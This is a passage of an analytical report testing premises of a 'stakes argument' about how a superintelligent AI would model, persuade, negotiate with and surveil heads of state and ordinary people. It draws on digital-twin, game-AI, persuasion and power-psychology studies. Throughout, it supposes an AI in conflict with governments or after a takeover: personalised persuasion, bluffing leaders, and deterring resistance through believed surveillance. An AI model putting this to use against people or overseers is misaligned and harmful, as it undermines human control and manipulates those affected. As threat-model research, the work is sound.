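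In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies using the same pool of twins as Peng and colleagues, to test whether richer profiles and newer models would help. They added a study of how supporters of the US parties think the other side sees them, where knowing a person's party should be especially useful. The twins could reproduce an experiment's average effect while giving little information about which individuals would differ from it. Newer models and richer profiles improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of human participants a study needs.

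A model can predict a group's average answer accurately without predicting each person's answer. If a perfect set of answers were shuffled at random among the participants, the average would still be exactly right, but the predictions for individuals would be useless. A model that was right only on average would be good enough for forecasting a region's wheat harvest, but not for dealing with a particular president.

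### How quickly the returns diminish

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) measured how prediction accuracy changed as models received personal data in smaller steps. It used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984, to test how well three open-weight language models could predict 500 people's answers to 183 questions. The models started with 38 demographic facts about each person, then received 728 of that person's other answers in four equal batches. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen 3, when it saw the data as questions and answers and reasoned before replying. The accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses.

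| Personal facts supplied | Accuracy | Correlation across participants |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 71.7% | 0.299 |
| 220 | 70.7% | 0.359 |
| 402 | 73.5% | 0.468 |
| 584 | 75.3% | 0.565 |
| 766 | 76.7% | 0.590 |

Averaged over all models and settings, the full data raised accuracy by 5.2 points and the correlation by 0.22. Most of both gains came from the second and third batches. The last batch added almost nothing to the correlation, a diminishing return consistent with the stakes argument. But the first batch did not raise average accuracy, so an AI that judged the data by that batch alone could stop too early, as it could with the weak readings of the negotiator.

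Kinzinger and Hartmann supplied questions in order, starting with those that best distinguish people. A random order worked about as well, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than this way of choosing it. They did not test choosing data for its relevance to the specific prediction, which is what an AI predicting a single decision would do.

Kinzinger and Hartmann found much larger gains than Peng and colleagues did in the Columbia study. With the full personal data, one setting of Qwen 3 scored 10.8 points higher than the same model with none, compared with a gain of 1.4 points in the Columbia study. One likely reason is that Kinzinger and Hartmann took the test questions from the same survey as the personal data, so a person's answers about work and housing could help predict their other answers on those topics.

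Large amounts of text can also be nearly useless. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and three open-weight models by giving them people's Facebook posts and having them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and neither did adding more posts. The models often placed people with very high or very low trait scores near the middle. When GPT-4 was given the trait scores themselves, it turned them into fairly consistent answers, so its main difficulty seems to have been inferring personality from posts. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. The problem still matters for predicting a head of state, because an AI would have many of that person's speeches and posts but probably no two-hour interview.

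If good data exist, using them is very cheap. At list prices, Park and colleagues' 244 predictions about one person cost $0.32 in computing with demographics and $0.72 with the interview. The interview version was nine points more accurate on the survey questions. Collecting the data cost far more, since each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of tests. At this level of detail, the stakes may therefore matter less than whether the data are available. An AI with interviews on file could afford to use them for the farmer as well as the head of state, and would need to be selective only about models that take much more computation.

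### Is retest agreement a ceiling?

The best twins in the table predicted 72.8% of survey answers, and people repeated 79.5% of their own. This might suggest that no model could gain more than another 6.7 points, but retest agreement is not a strict upper limit. Suppose that a person answers yes to some question 70% of the time, depending on their mood, and that each answer is independent of the last. Two of their answers will agree with probability

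0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

If a person answers yes to a question 70% of the time, a model that always predicts yes will be right 70% of the time. Retest agreement compares one noisy answer with another, while a model can choose the most likely answer.

This sometimes happens with real questions. In the Stanford team's earlier analysis with GPT-4o, the twins matched people's first answers about having a supervisor at work about 5% more often than the people's own second answers did.

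Retest agreement may also overstate how predictable people are, because they can remember their answers from two weeks earlier. The Stanford participants answered 108 of 131 survey questions more consistently than expected from an earlier analysis of the same survey. That analysis had already separated random error from real changes of opinion.

Noise in people's answers explains only part of the twins' remaining error. For questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the twins' answers and the participants', and correcting for noise in both raised it to 0.74. If noise were the only problem, the corrected correlation would be close to 1. The twins are therefore missing stable differences between people that a better model or better data might capture.

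Training can correct some of the twins' errors. The researchers trained a smaller open-weight model on other participants' answers to the same questions. The model reached 75.2% with interviews and surveys, but a model trained the same way with demographics alone reached only 62.2%. Other people's answers helped mainly when combined with detailed information about the individual.

Brunet (2026) proposes in *Identity from the Outside* that a good copy of a person should match the whole distribution of responses the person might give, instead of reproducing one recorded response. This standard suits an AI that is choosing what to do, since the calculation for the negotiator used probabilities throughout. Park and colleagues tested something similar by having the AI twins of 200 participants give a probability for each possible answer. On a scale where 0 means no better than quoting how the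 whole sample answered and 1 means perfect prediction, the twins scored 0.03 with demographics, 0.21 with interviews, and 0.28 with interviews and surveys. If a president's decision depends on mood or on chance events that day, a more detailed model could improve the AI's probability estimates but could not make it certain.

### From survey respondents to heads of state

These studies vary the data a model receives but barely change the depth of simulation. They can show how much a digital twin improves on a demographic profile, but not how much a causal model or a brain emulation would add. The closest they come to varying depth is letting the language model reason for longer. Park and colleagues tried several levels of reasoning effort on 64 participants and found no difference in accuracy. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that reasoning before answering improved the correlation across participants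 but not the accuracy.

Extra reasoning may add little to predictions of survey answers because people can answer questions such as how much they trust banks without much deliberation. It might well help more in predicting whether a head of state will cut the power to a data centre, since that decision requires reasoning through the consequences. None of the digital twin studies here tests this.

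The participants were also ordinary people with no reason to resist prediction. A leader in a crisis has advisers, secret information and good reasons to bluff. Leaders may also have unusual personalities, and the models that used Facebook posts were often inaccurate for people with extreme traits. More relevant evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the CIA's simulated leaders or experiments on personalised persuasion.

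Finally, the results describe current language models. A superintelligence might notice things in an interview that Claude misses, which would make personal data more valuable. It might instead know so much about people in general that it needed less data about each one. The value of personal data stayed about the same from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence about a superintelligence. A superintelligence could also collect its own data. The twins were limited to what volunteers happened to say, whereas an AI could make a head of state a small offer and watch the response before making a large one.

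## Whether modeling a particular opponent improves results

Premise 3 of the stakes argument assumes that an AI can turn a better prediction of someone into a better result. Games are a good place to check this because their results are easy to measure. Poker provides some evidence against the premise, since the best-known programs beat some of the world's best players with almost no information about them as individuals.

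### Winning without knowing the opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone, including an opponent who has studied them for years. If both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. Two-player poker also has an equilibrium strategy that no opponent can expect to beat. It makes money against weak players, because their mistakes lose them chips whether or not anyone tries to exploit them.

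Libratus beat top professionals at two-player poker in 2017. Pluribus did the same at six-player poker in 2019, though *SpinGPT* (2025) notes that one top professional finished roughly even. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), both programs worked out a "blueprint" strategy by playing against themselves. They started from random play and repeatedly shifted towards the choices that would have done better. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, says that programs of this kind do not exploit an opponent's weaknesses as a human player would. They ignore everything the opponent did in earlier hands.

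Such a program still has to assume something about the opponent when it looks ahead, but the assumption can be very crude. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) lets the opponent choose among a few strategies for the rest of the hand. One way to get them is to bias the program's own blueprint towards folding, calling or raising. In the experiments, none of the strategies came from a real player's record, and four were enough for the second betting round and ten for the first.

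Libratus did take advantage of human habits in a broader sense. It often bet far more than the size of the pot, which strong players had avoided because they associated it with bad play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as exploiting patterns in human expectations. But the habit was common among professionals, and Libratus had found these bets by playing against itself.

Diplomacy is different because it is hard to win without allies. Its seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, used the board and its conversations with the other players to predict what each would do, then chose its moves and messages accordingly. In 40 anonymous online games, its average score was more than double that of the human players. A strategy that ignored what France had just promised Germany would have done badly. Cicero worked only from the current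 game, however, and had no record of each player's past. Its success shows the value of predicting particular people, but is weaker evidence for the value of knowing their life histories.

Chess researchers have built models of individual players but have not shown that using them wins more games. Ordinary chess programs beat every human by looking for the move that works best against the strongest reply. Maia instead imitates human players of a given skill level. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) adapted Maia to individuals and predicted their moves with 4–5% higher accuracy than the best group model, but needed about 5,000 games per player to show an improvement. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) gained about 1.9 percentage points from only 20 games. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that counting correctly predicted moves misses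 the natural variability of human play. All three papers study how well a model imitates a player, so they cannot show how many more games someone would win by using it, which is probably very few against a much weaker opponent.

### The risk of exploiting a habit

A safe strategy can earn much less than one that exploits a particular opponent's habits. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, uniformly random play averages 0 per round against this player. Always playing paper averages 0.25, but an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every time.

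| Strategy | Average gain while the habit lasts | Average loss if the opponent adapts perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Rock one third of the time, paper two thirds | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy gets two thirds of the available gain at one third of the risk. It yields an average gain if the opponent has adapted in up to a third of the rounds, whereas always playing paper does so only up to a fifth. A model of a particular person is therefore less useful when the AI is unsure the model is right, and the AI should then act on it only partly.

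Poker researchers have used this idea since 2007. A method called the restricted Nash response assumes that the opponent follows the model with some probability and otherwise plays however they like. The program then finds the best strategy against that mixture. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) adds a check that calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from the new strategy before the program uses it. The check works only in games small enough to solve completely. An AI bargaining with a head of state could not calculate its worst case this way, because it could not list everything the other side might do.

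*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) measured how much a memory of past hands adds to a program's winnings. The program trained on two miniature versions of poker, partly against opponents with deliberate flaws such as betting too aggressively. In the larger game, Leduc hold'em, it won about 1.0 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand from these flawed opponents, while a similar program trained only against versions of itself won about 0.5. In the smaller game, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. With its memory switched off, the new program won roughly half as much, so much of the gain came from its record of the opponent's past hands. It also stayed close to the equilibrium result against opponents who played the equilibrium strategy.

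This is good evidence that modelling an opponent can improve results, but the conditions were favourable because the flawed players never changed their habits, however much they lost. In Leduc, the program also did about as well against flawed players it had never met as against those from its training, which suggests that it had learned to recognise types of player. For an AI modelling a person, the equivalent would be a short personal profile.

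Real opponents change how they play. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) tests a program against four kinds of change. To decide whether to adapt, the program separately estimates whether adapting is safe at that point and whether it is worth using limited capacity now when a better opportunity may come later. The second estimate is a way of allocating limited compute to one opponent over time.

In some games, opponents can also protect themselves completely by choosing at random. Nobody can gain an advantage from a detailed model of a player who picks rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die, because even a perfect emulation of the player's brain would not predict the die. A head of state who expected a superintelligence to predict them could randomize some decisions, such as when to inspect a data centre, but it would be harder to randomize whether to surrender.

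### How many levels of reasoning are useful

Predicting an opponent gets more complicated if the opponent is also predicting the AI. Suppose a level-0 player in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock out of habit. A level-1 player expects rock and chooses paper, a level-2 player expects paper and chooses scissors, and a level-3 player expects scissors and chooses rock again. The number of cases can grow quickly with each level. If the AI considers three possible versions of the opponent, each of which considers three possible versions of the AI, it has nine cases to work through.

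People do not seem to reason many levels deep. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) report that Colin Camerer and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to a large collection of human games and found an average depth of 1.5. If depths follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for how counts spread around an average, as the model assumes, about 81% of people reason at level 2 or below. Albrecht and Stone also describe simulations by Harmen de Weerd and colleagues in which artificial agents played repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiated with one another. The agents gained no significant benefit from reasoning beyond level 2.

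Reasoning at a higher level can even make a player do worse. A level-3 player expects a level-2 opponent, so they choose rock and lose to a level-1 player's paper. The best choice against any player is one level above theirs, so the AI needs to know only how far ahead the person usually thinks here. A few past decisions might reveal this.

The average may understate how many levels deep the most important people in a contest reason. Most experimental subjects have little time and little money at stake, whereas a president has advisers whose job is to work out what the other side expects. But even if a government reasoned at level 4 or 5, a superintelligence could probably reason one level deeper, so the computation required gives it little reason to model opponents crudely. The simulations do suggest, however, that adding levels would soon stop helping.

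### Personal data and persuasion

Persuasion experiments come closer to how an AI might use a model of a person. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a human without it.

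This figure combines the effect of personal data with the difference between GPT-4 and a human. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without it. In an *Author Correction* from September 2026, Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. They now estimate that personal data raised the odds by 48.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data might have had no effect or might have more than doubled the odds.

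*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment with a more precise estimate. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. Some models were given only the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it, while others also received demographic and political facts about them. Without personal data, a conversation moved people's opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personal data added 0.43 points on average, and no more than 1 point with any method tested. By comparison, telling a model to give people facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

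Earlier results were mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones, across studies with a total of 1,788 participants. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for tailored political messages, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage.

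The 2026 experiments still do not show that tailoring has a large effect. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people an expert recommendation about a flood barrier for a fictional city, then had an assistant based on GPT-5.4 argue against it. In a neutral tone, the assistant reduced participants' confidence in the experts by about 7 points less when it related its arguments to their jobs, studies or hobbies than when it did not. With a warm tone, tailoring no longer made the assistant less persuasive, but the warm, tailored version was no more persuasive than the neutral, untailored one. In every version, more than half of those who had accepted the experts' recommendation rejected it after the conversation. The tailoring was crude, since the assistant told people it was using their background, which may have made them suspicious.

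Using an inaccurate profile of someone can hurt persuasion more than using an accurate one helps. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) asked participants to divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities after reading an appeal from each. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were written for a very different person. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored appeals did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, tailored appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic ones 11.1%. But when readers in the second experiment rated the AI-written appeals for persuasiveness out of 7, tailored and generic ones scored almost the same (4.93 and 4.94), while those written for the wrong kind of person scored 4.55. An AI with an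 uncertain profile of someone might therefore do better to ignore it.

Detailed models may still be useful for persuasion. Most of these experiments gave the AI basic demographic facts, which barely improved the digital twins' predictions either, and none gave it a two-hour interview or a causal model of how the person reaches decisions. The AI could also learn about people as it talked to them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than a written message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Some of that advantage may come from answering the particular objections a person raises, though a conversation also leaves room for more arguments.

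Repeated contact seems to matter too, even without a model of the particular person. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Some versions of the model remembered earlier conversations or had a summary of a long survey about the person, while others had neither. How close people felt to the model and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. The study was about advice, so it does not show whether the models could have used that closeness to change anyone's mind.

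### Negotiation between AI agents

Negotiators, unlike poker players, can reject the result by walking away, and this changes which strategies work. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited 253 people to write instructions for AI negotiators, then had every agent negotiate with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. Some were over a single price, such as the price of a chair. Others covered several issues, such as the terms of a lease, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

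In the competition, agents with friendlier, more sympathetic instructions reached agreement more often, and they earned more points overall in negotiations over several issues. But when they reached a deal, they got worse terms than colder agents, while dominant agents got better ones. An agent that could tell which opponents were about to walk away might be warm with those and firm with the rest. That would be a direct benefit of modelling the other side, but the competition did not test it, because each agent used one set of general instructions against everyone. All the agents also ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini.

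*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) shows that the other negotiator is not always the most important thing to understand. It compared nine negotiating agent designs and nine agents based on language models in a market where several sellers' agents competed for too few buyers. One agent had learned only from isolated two-party negotiations, and its rate of finding a partner collapsed once it had rivals. The same design avoided the collapse after training against rivals, but then failed because its inputs in the market differed from those in its training. Even a perfect model of one buyer would have helped little if a rival had already made that buyer a better offer.

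### When a model of the person pays

No experiment has yet varied the detail in an AI's model of its opponent and measured how well the AI does in a serious negotiation, but the games and experiments suggest where the gains would be largest.

The most important condition for modeling a particular opponent to help is that no safe default strategy exists. Random play protects a rock-paper-scissors player against any opponent, but no offer is both good for the AI and acceptable to every negotiator. If the AI needs someone's consent, it has to know what they would accept. A general is more like a poker opponent if the AI can bypass the general's troops, and more like an ally in Diplomacy if it needs the general's signature.

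Detail is also more useful when the outcome depends on only a few people. An AI that wanted to shift public opinion could rely on the average effect of a good argument, because it would not need to win over anyone in particular. Detail that added half a point might still be worthwhile across millions of people if the data were already available. But having few players is not enough by itself to make a model of the opponent necessary, since two-player poker has a safe strategy that works without one.

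Repeated dealings with the same person give the AI a record to learn from and more chances to make the effort of building a model worthwhile. But the other person learns too. A president who has lost three rounds of talks will start to wonder how the AI knew what they would accept, and may change negotiators before the fourth.

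## How people and governments model the powerful and the powerless

Premises 5 and 6 of the stakes argument imply that an AI would model powerful people closely while they can still affect the outcome, and everyone else crudely. Nobody can yet observe such an AI. But people and governments also have limited attention and must choose whom to study, so their behaviour is some evidence about whether modellers tend to use more detail when the stakes are higher. When people plan around objects, they mostly attend to what matters for the plan. The evidence on how people think about each other is mixed, and some governments have kept detailed files on people with almost no power.

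### Which obstacles people notice

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Ho, Abel and colleagues asked participants to steer a dot through mazes to a goal. In the first experiment, 161 people each completed 12 mazes with seven obstacles per maze. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. All the obstacles were in plain view, but people were much more aware of some than of others.

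Ho and colleagues predicted these ratings with a rule similar to the one for refining a model of a negotiator. Let c be the set of obstacles a person keeps in mind. U(π_c) is the result of using the best plan that takes only those obstacles into account, and C(c) is the number of obstacles in the set. The value of this simplified picture is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

Each step toward the goal subtracts 1 from U, and so does each obstacle kept in mind. An obstacle is therefore worth keeping in mind only if overlooking it would add more than about one step. Suppose a wall blocks what looks like the shortest route, and a person needs 16 steps if they overlook the wall but 12 if they notice it. Noticing it saves four steps, which outweighs the 1 subtracted for keeping it in mind. Noticing an obstacle in a corner that no sensible route goes near saves no steps, so the person should ignore it.

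People's ratings followed these predictions, but they might have just noticed whatever was near their path. Ho and colleagues therefore designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still important for choosing it. After each maze, participants saw two obstacles and chose the one that had been there. The rule predicted which obstacles they remembered and how confident they were. Two other groups saw the same layouts but didn't have to plan, because they were doing an unrelated task or following a trail of breadcrumbs. What these groups remembered only partly explained what the planners remembered, so planning itself seems to have affected which obstacles people noticed.

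The rule describes a good simplification but not how anyone could find it. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that to calculate exactly what is lost by ignoring an obstacle, a person would have to work through the maze with every obstacle included. That takes more effort than not simplifying at all. In their alternative model, a person starts with an almost empty picture of the maze and imagines moving along a route. The person adds an obstacle when the route is about to hit it, and may forget it after passing it.

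This model fits people's behaviour better than the original model does in two experiments where Ho and colleagues hid the obstacles until participants moved the mouse over them. Its predictions of which obstacles people would uncover correlated with what they did at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the original's. The two models did about equally well on a memory test.

An AI that worked this way might make a plan, discover that the plan depended on the head of an electricity company, and only then model that person in detail. It would not need to rank eight billion people by importance first. This would save a lot of computation, but the AI would miss people who mattered only to plans it never considered. It would also study some people who stood in the way of its first plan but made no difference to the final result.

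The maze experiments varied which obstacles mattered, but not how much was at stake in the maze as a whole. They support the claim that planners leave out irrelevant detail, an idea close to value equivalence. They do not show that people use more detail when they have more to lose.

### Studying the people in charge

Social psychologists have tested something closer to the stakes argument by varying outcome dependency, the degree to which one person controls another's results. Fiske (1993) proposed in *Controlling other people* that people without power pay close attention to those who control their outcomes, because they want to predict and influence them, and so form complex impressions of the powerful. The powerful pay less attention to the people below them and are more likely to stereotype them.

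Fiske gave three reasons for this. The powerful don't need to pay attention to others to control their own outcomes, they tend to have too much else to attend to, and those with a strong need for dominance may not want to pay attention. The first reason is a human version of premise 6, and the second is a human version of scarce compute. The third has no obvious equivalent in an AI.

Fiske had already found support for the first half of the theory. *Outcome dependency and attention to inconsistent information* (Erber and Fiske, 1984) reports two studies with 102 students in total. Students whose outcomes depended on another person paid more attention to information that contradicted their expectations of that person, but no more to information that confirmed them. When they thought aloud in the second study, they also said more about the person's lasting characteristics while reading the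 contradictory information. This is a sensible use of extra attention, since information that confirms a prediction is unlikely to change what anyone does.

*The impression formation processes of asymmetrically dependent individuals* (Stevens, 1993), a thesis supervised by Fiske, gives a sense of how large such effects are. In it, 77 students expected to invent educational games with a partner, who did not exist. Some could win $50 for their own ideas, others only for what they did with the partner. The students saw test scores that made the partner look competent or incompetent, then read ten sentences, half of which contradicted the scores.

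Students who did not depend on the partner spent 74 seconds on the contradictory sentences and 79 on the others. Students who depended on a partner with nothing to gain from them spent about 77 seconds on each. The shift was in the predicted direction but amounted to only a few seconds. More strikingly, these dependent students explained away what they read about half as often as the independent ones. In an earlier study, Stevens and Fiske found no special attention to contradictory information, though dependent students may have read for slightly longer overall.

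Dependence can also make people less accurate. In Stevens's second experiment, some students believed that the other person would judge their work and award the prizes. These students interpreted what they read in a way that made their judge seem more competent, which Stevens attributes to a wish to protect their self-esteem. An AI might have no self-esteem to protect, but the experiment shows that people do not always model others more accurately when the stakes are higher.

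### When powerful people belong to one group

High stakes do not always lead people to see the powerful as individuals. Dépret and Fiske (1999), in *Perceiving the Powerful*, varied how much control other people had over participants' outcomes, and whether those people came from several groups or all from one. Participants did not belong to any of the groups.

Dépret and Fiske found that participants paid more attention to more powerful people as individuals, and drew more conclusions about their personalities, if those people came from different groups. If they all came from one group, greater power did not have this effect. Instead, participants identified more strongly with their own group, favoured it, and felt more negative emotion. The researchers interpret this as a group uniting under threat.

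This result matters for premise 5, which assumes that powerful people each get a detailed model. A person might think carefully about a president, a banker and a rebel commander individually, but think of three equally powerful generals only as "the generals". An AI would not necessarily share the emotions behind this, but it could have a practical reason to do something similar. If the generals always act together, one model of how they reach decisions may predict everything the AI needs to know. Separate models would be worthwhile if one general might break with the others, because the AI would gain from knowing which one.

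### How the powerful see their subordinates

In the second half of the theory, Fiske argues that people with power neglect the individuality of those without it. Goodwin, Gubin and colleagues tested this in four studies, reported in *Power Can Bias Impression Processes* (2000). In the first, participants who had control over which applicants would get an internship paid more attention than other participants did to details that fitted a stereotype. In the second, people with dominant personalities showed the same pattern.

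The third study varied control and dependence separately. Powerful participants again paid extra attention to details that fitted the stereotype of a powerless person, but they also paid less attention to details that contradicted it. In the fourth study, people with power relied less than people without power on the individual traits of potential subordinates when forming impressions of them.

The stakes argument explains only part of this. If somebody's behaviour can't affect you, it makes sense to ignore details that would complicate your view of them. But an agent trying to save attention would not spend more of it on details it already expected. Fiske argues that stereotyping is itself a way of exercising control, because it helps justify the existing order. The extra attention would then have a purpose other than prediction.

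In *Power can increase stereotyping*, Phillips and Guinote asked hotel managers and their subordinates to judge whether someone was suitable for a job. The subordinates paid more attention to information about the person as an individual than the managers did.

### When the powerful pay closer attention

Other experiments have found the opposite. In *When Power Does Not Corrupt* (Overbeck and Park, 2001), students played either a professor or a student in an email exchange with four computer scripts posing as people in the other role, each with a distinct personality, such as irresponsible or rigid. The emails contained the same 24 facts for both roles, 12 relevant to the request being discussed and 12 irrelevant. A second study used the roles of judge and attorney. The table shows how many facts of each type participants remembered, and how many they could match to the right person when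 prompted.

| Average score out of 12 | Professors | Students | Judges | Attorneys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts recalled | 5.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Irrelevant facts recalled | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Relevant facts matched to the right person | 8.5 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Irrelevant facts matched to the right person | 7.1 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 5.4 |

The professors knew much more about the students than the students knew about them, although the professors' outcomes did not depend on the students. The professors were also better at telling the four personalities apart. Overbeck and Park argue that real power comes with responsibilities, and that a manager who knows nothing about the staff will do the job badly. In a third study, they gave powerful participants a task that directed their sense of responsibility towards the organisation instead of the people in it, and found that this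 could weaken their advantage.

The rule for the value of information suggests another reason for the difference. The professors had to grant or refuse each request, and the relevant facts could change their decision. The students mostly waited for an answer. They could have used what they learned to write more persuasive requests, but nothing tangible depended on the replies, so they had little incentive to try. Overbeck and Park partly addressed this in the second study by giving the attorneys extra questions that made them think about the judges' replies. The gap in memory for relevant facts shrank but did not disappear.

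For premise 6, this means that an AI might still be interested in someone who had lost the power to affect it, if it had many decisions to make about that person. Whether it would have many after a takeover is a separate question.

Ulatowska and Cislak (2022), in *Power and lie detection*, also expected power to make people less perceptive, but found a small effect in the other direction. In the first of three studies, managers watching mock job interviews caught 49% of the lies and non-managerial employees caught 34%, though random guessing would catch half. The managers seem to have done better mainly because they were more suspicious. They judged 54% of the candidates truthful, compared with 64% for the other employees, so their higher score is weak evidence that they understood the candidates better.

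In the wider research, whether powerful people understand others more accurately depends on what "accurate" means. People whom researchers assign to a higher position tend to remember others' words better. They seem to be worse at interpreting others' behaviour in live conversations, although problems with the methods make that finding doubtful. Dominant people also tend to judge others more accurately if they are empathic and responsible, and less accurately if they are aggressive and egoistic.

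Even when people notice the powerful, their impressions may not be very rich. *How your power affects my impression of you* (Orghian, de Almeida and colleagues, 2019) found that participants who read descriptions of people's behaviour inferred both good and bad traits for powerless people, but only good ones for the powerful and for people whose power was irrelevant. If Fiske's theory applied to every encounter with a powerful person, participants would be expected to form a more balanced picture of the powerful. The theory may apply only when the observer's own outcomes are at stake.

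Overall, the psychological research supports a weaker claim than premises 5 and 6. People look more closely at someone when they expect to gain from it, such as when that person has power over them or when they have to make a decision about that person. The effects of dependence are often small, and the experiments mostly involved students who spent about an hour on an artificial task.

### Profiles of foreign leaders

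The stakes argument fits governments better when they deal with other governments. According to The New York Times' *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), teams of CIA analysts combine public information with what spies collect to write profiles that can predict how foreign leaders will behave.

In the best-known example, the CIA gave President Jimmy Carter profiles of the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, and the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, whom he brought to Camp David in September 1978 to negotiate peace. The profiles came from a unit founded by the psychiatrist Jerrold Post to study the personalities of foreign leaders. The unit also analyzed how the two men's styles might clash in a negotiation. Begin concentrated on details and exact wording, while Sadat cared about the broad outcome and was impatient with details.

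The talks had the features that make a model of a particular person most valuable. Carter had no safe default, because he needed both men to agree. They were also hard to replace, and it was uncertain which issues each might give way on. The summit produced an agreement after 13 days, but nobody can say how much the profiles contributed, because there is no equivalent summit without profiles to compare it with.

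The CIA has since automated part of this work. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the agency had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. These are, in this report's terms, digital twins of people who never agreed to take part. The article does not report how accurately the twins predict the real leaders. Digital twins of ordinary volunteers did much worse in games for real money than on surveys, so a chatbot that convincingly imitates how a president talks might still be a poor guide to what the president would do in a crisis.

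Governments usually know ordinary people abroad only through statistics such as census counts, opinion polls, unemployment rates and harvest estimates. This division between leaders and populations closely matches premise 5, and it is a deliberate choice by institutions with large budgets rather than a quirk of human attention.

### Detailed files on ordinary citizens

Some governments have studied their own citizens in far more detail than this pattern suggests. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees and more than 170,000 informants, or roughly one in sixty of the country's about 16 million people. Informants reported on their colleagues, friends and sometimes spouses. The Stasi left more than 100 kilometres of files, many of them about people with no political office.

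A more recent case is the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where police have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to monitor the population, especially Uyghurs and other Muslims. A 2019 Human Rights Watch analysis of the system's mobile app found that it asked officials to record personal details as specific as height and blood type. It also directed their attention to people who behaved in ways the authorities considered suspicious, such as no longer using a smartphone or having little contact with neighbours. The New York Times also mentions cities in authoritarian countries where AI-powered cameras constantly watch the population.

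These cases show that governments do not necessarily ignore people without power. One explanation is that a government does not know in advance who will become a threat. An electrician may seem harmless until he starts organising a strike, as Lech Wałęsa did in Poland in 1980. Most citizens pose little threat, but a government that wants to find the exceptions early has to collect at least some information about everyone.

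Surveillance can serve purposes other than prediction. East German officials had to decide who could travel, study or get a promotion, and files helped them make and enforce those decisions. People who thought they might be under observation also had a reason to behave, whether or not anyone read their files. An AI could deter resistance in the same way without using much computation on each person, as long as people believed it was watching.

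East Germany's files on its citizens are better evidence that governments watch powerless people than that they watch people who pose no threat. Its rulers had good reason to fear their citizens. No single protester could have brought down the government, but protesters together helped to do so in 1989, despite all the files. An AI could safely stop watching people only if it were confident that they could not threaten it, either individually or collectively.

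### What changes when attention is cheap

The second reason Fiske gave for powerful people neglecting their subordinates was overload. A manager with 200 employees can't get to know all of them, while each employee may have only one manager to study. An AI could run many copies of itself and assign one to each person. If powerful people neglect subordinates mostly because of overload, an AI with plenty of hardware might not do the same.

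Human attention also has limits that have little to do with the value of information. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the maze data from Ho and colleagues and ran a new experiment. People who noticed one obstacle also tended to notice its neighbours, even when these were irrelevant to the route. Their awareness was closer to the ideal when the important obstacles were all on one side of the maze, because people find it easier to attend to one half of their visual field. An AI that takes in information differently would probably make different mistakes.

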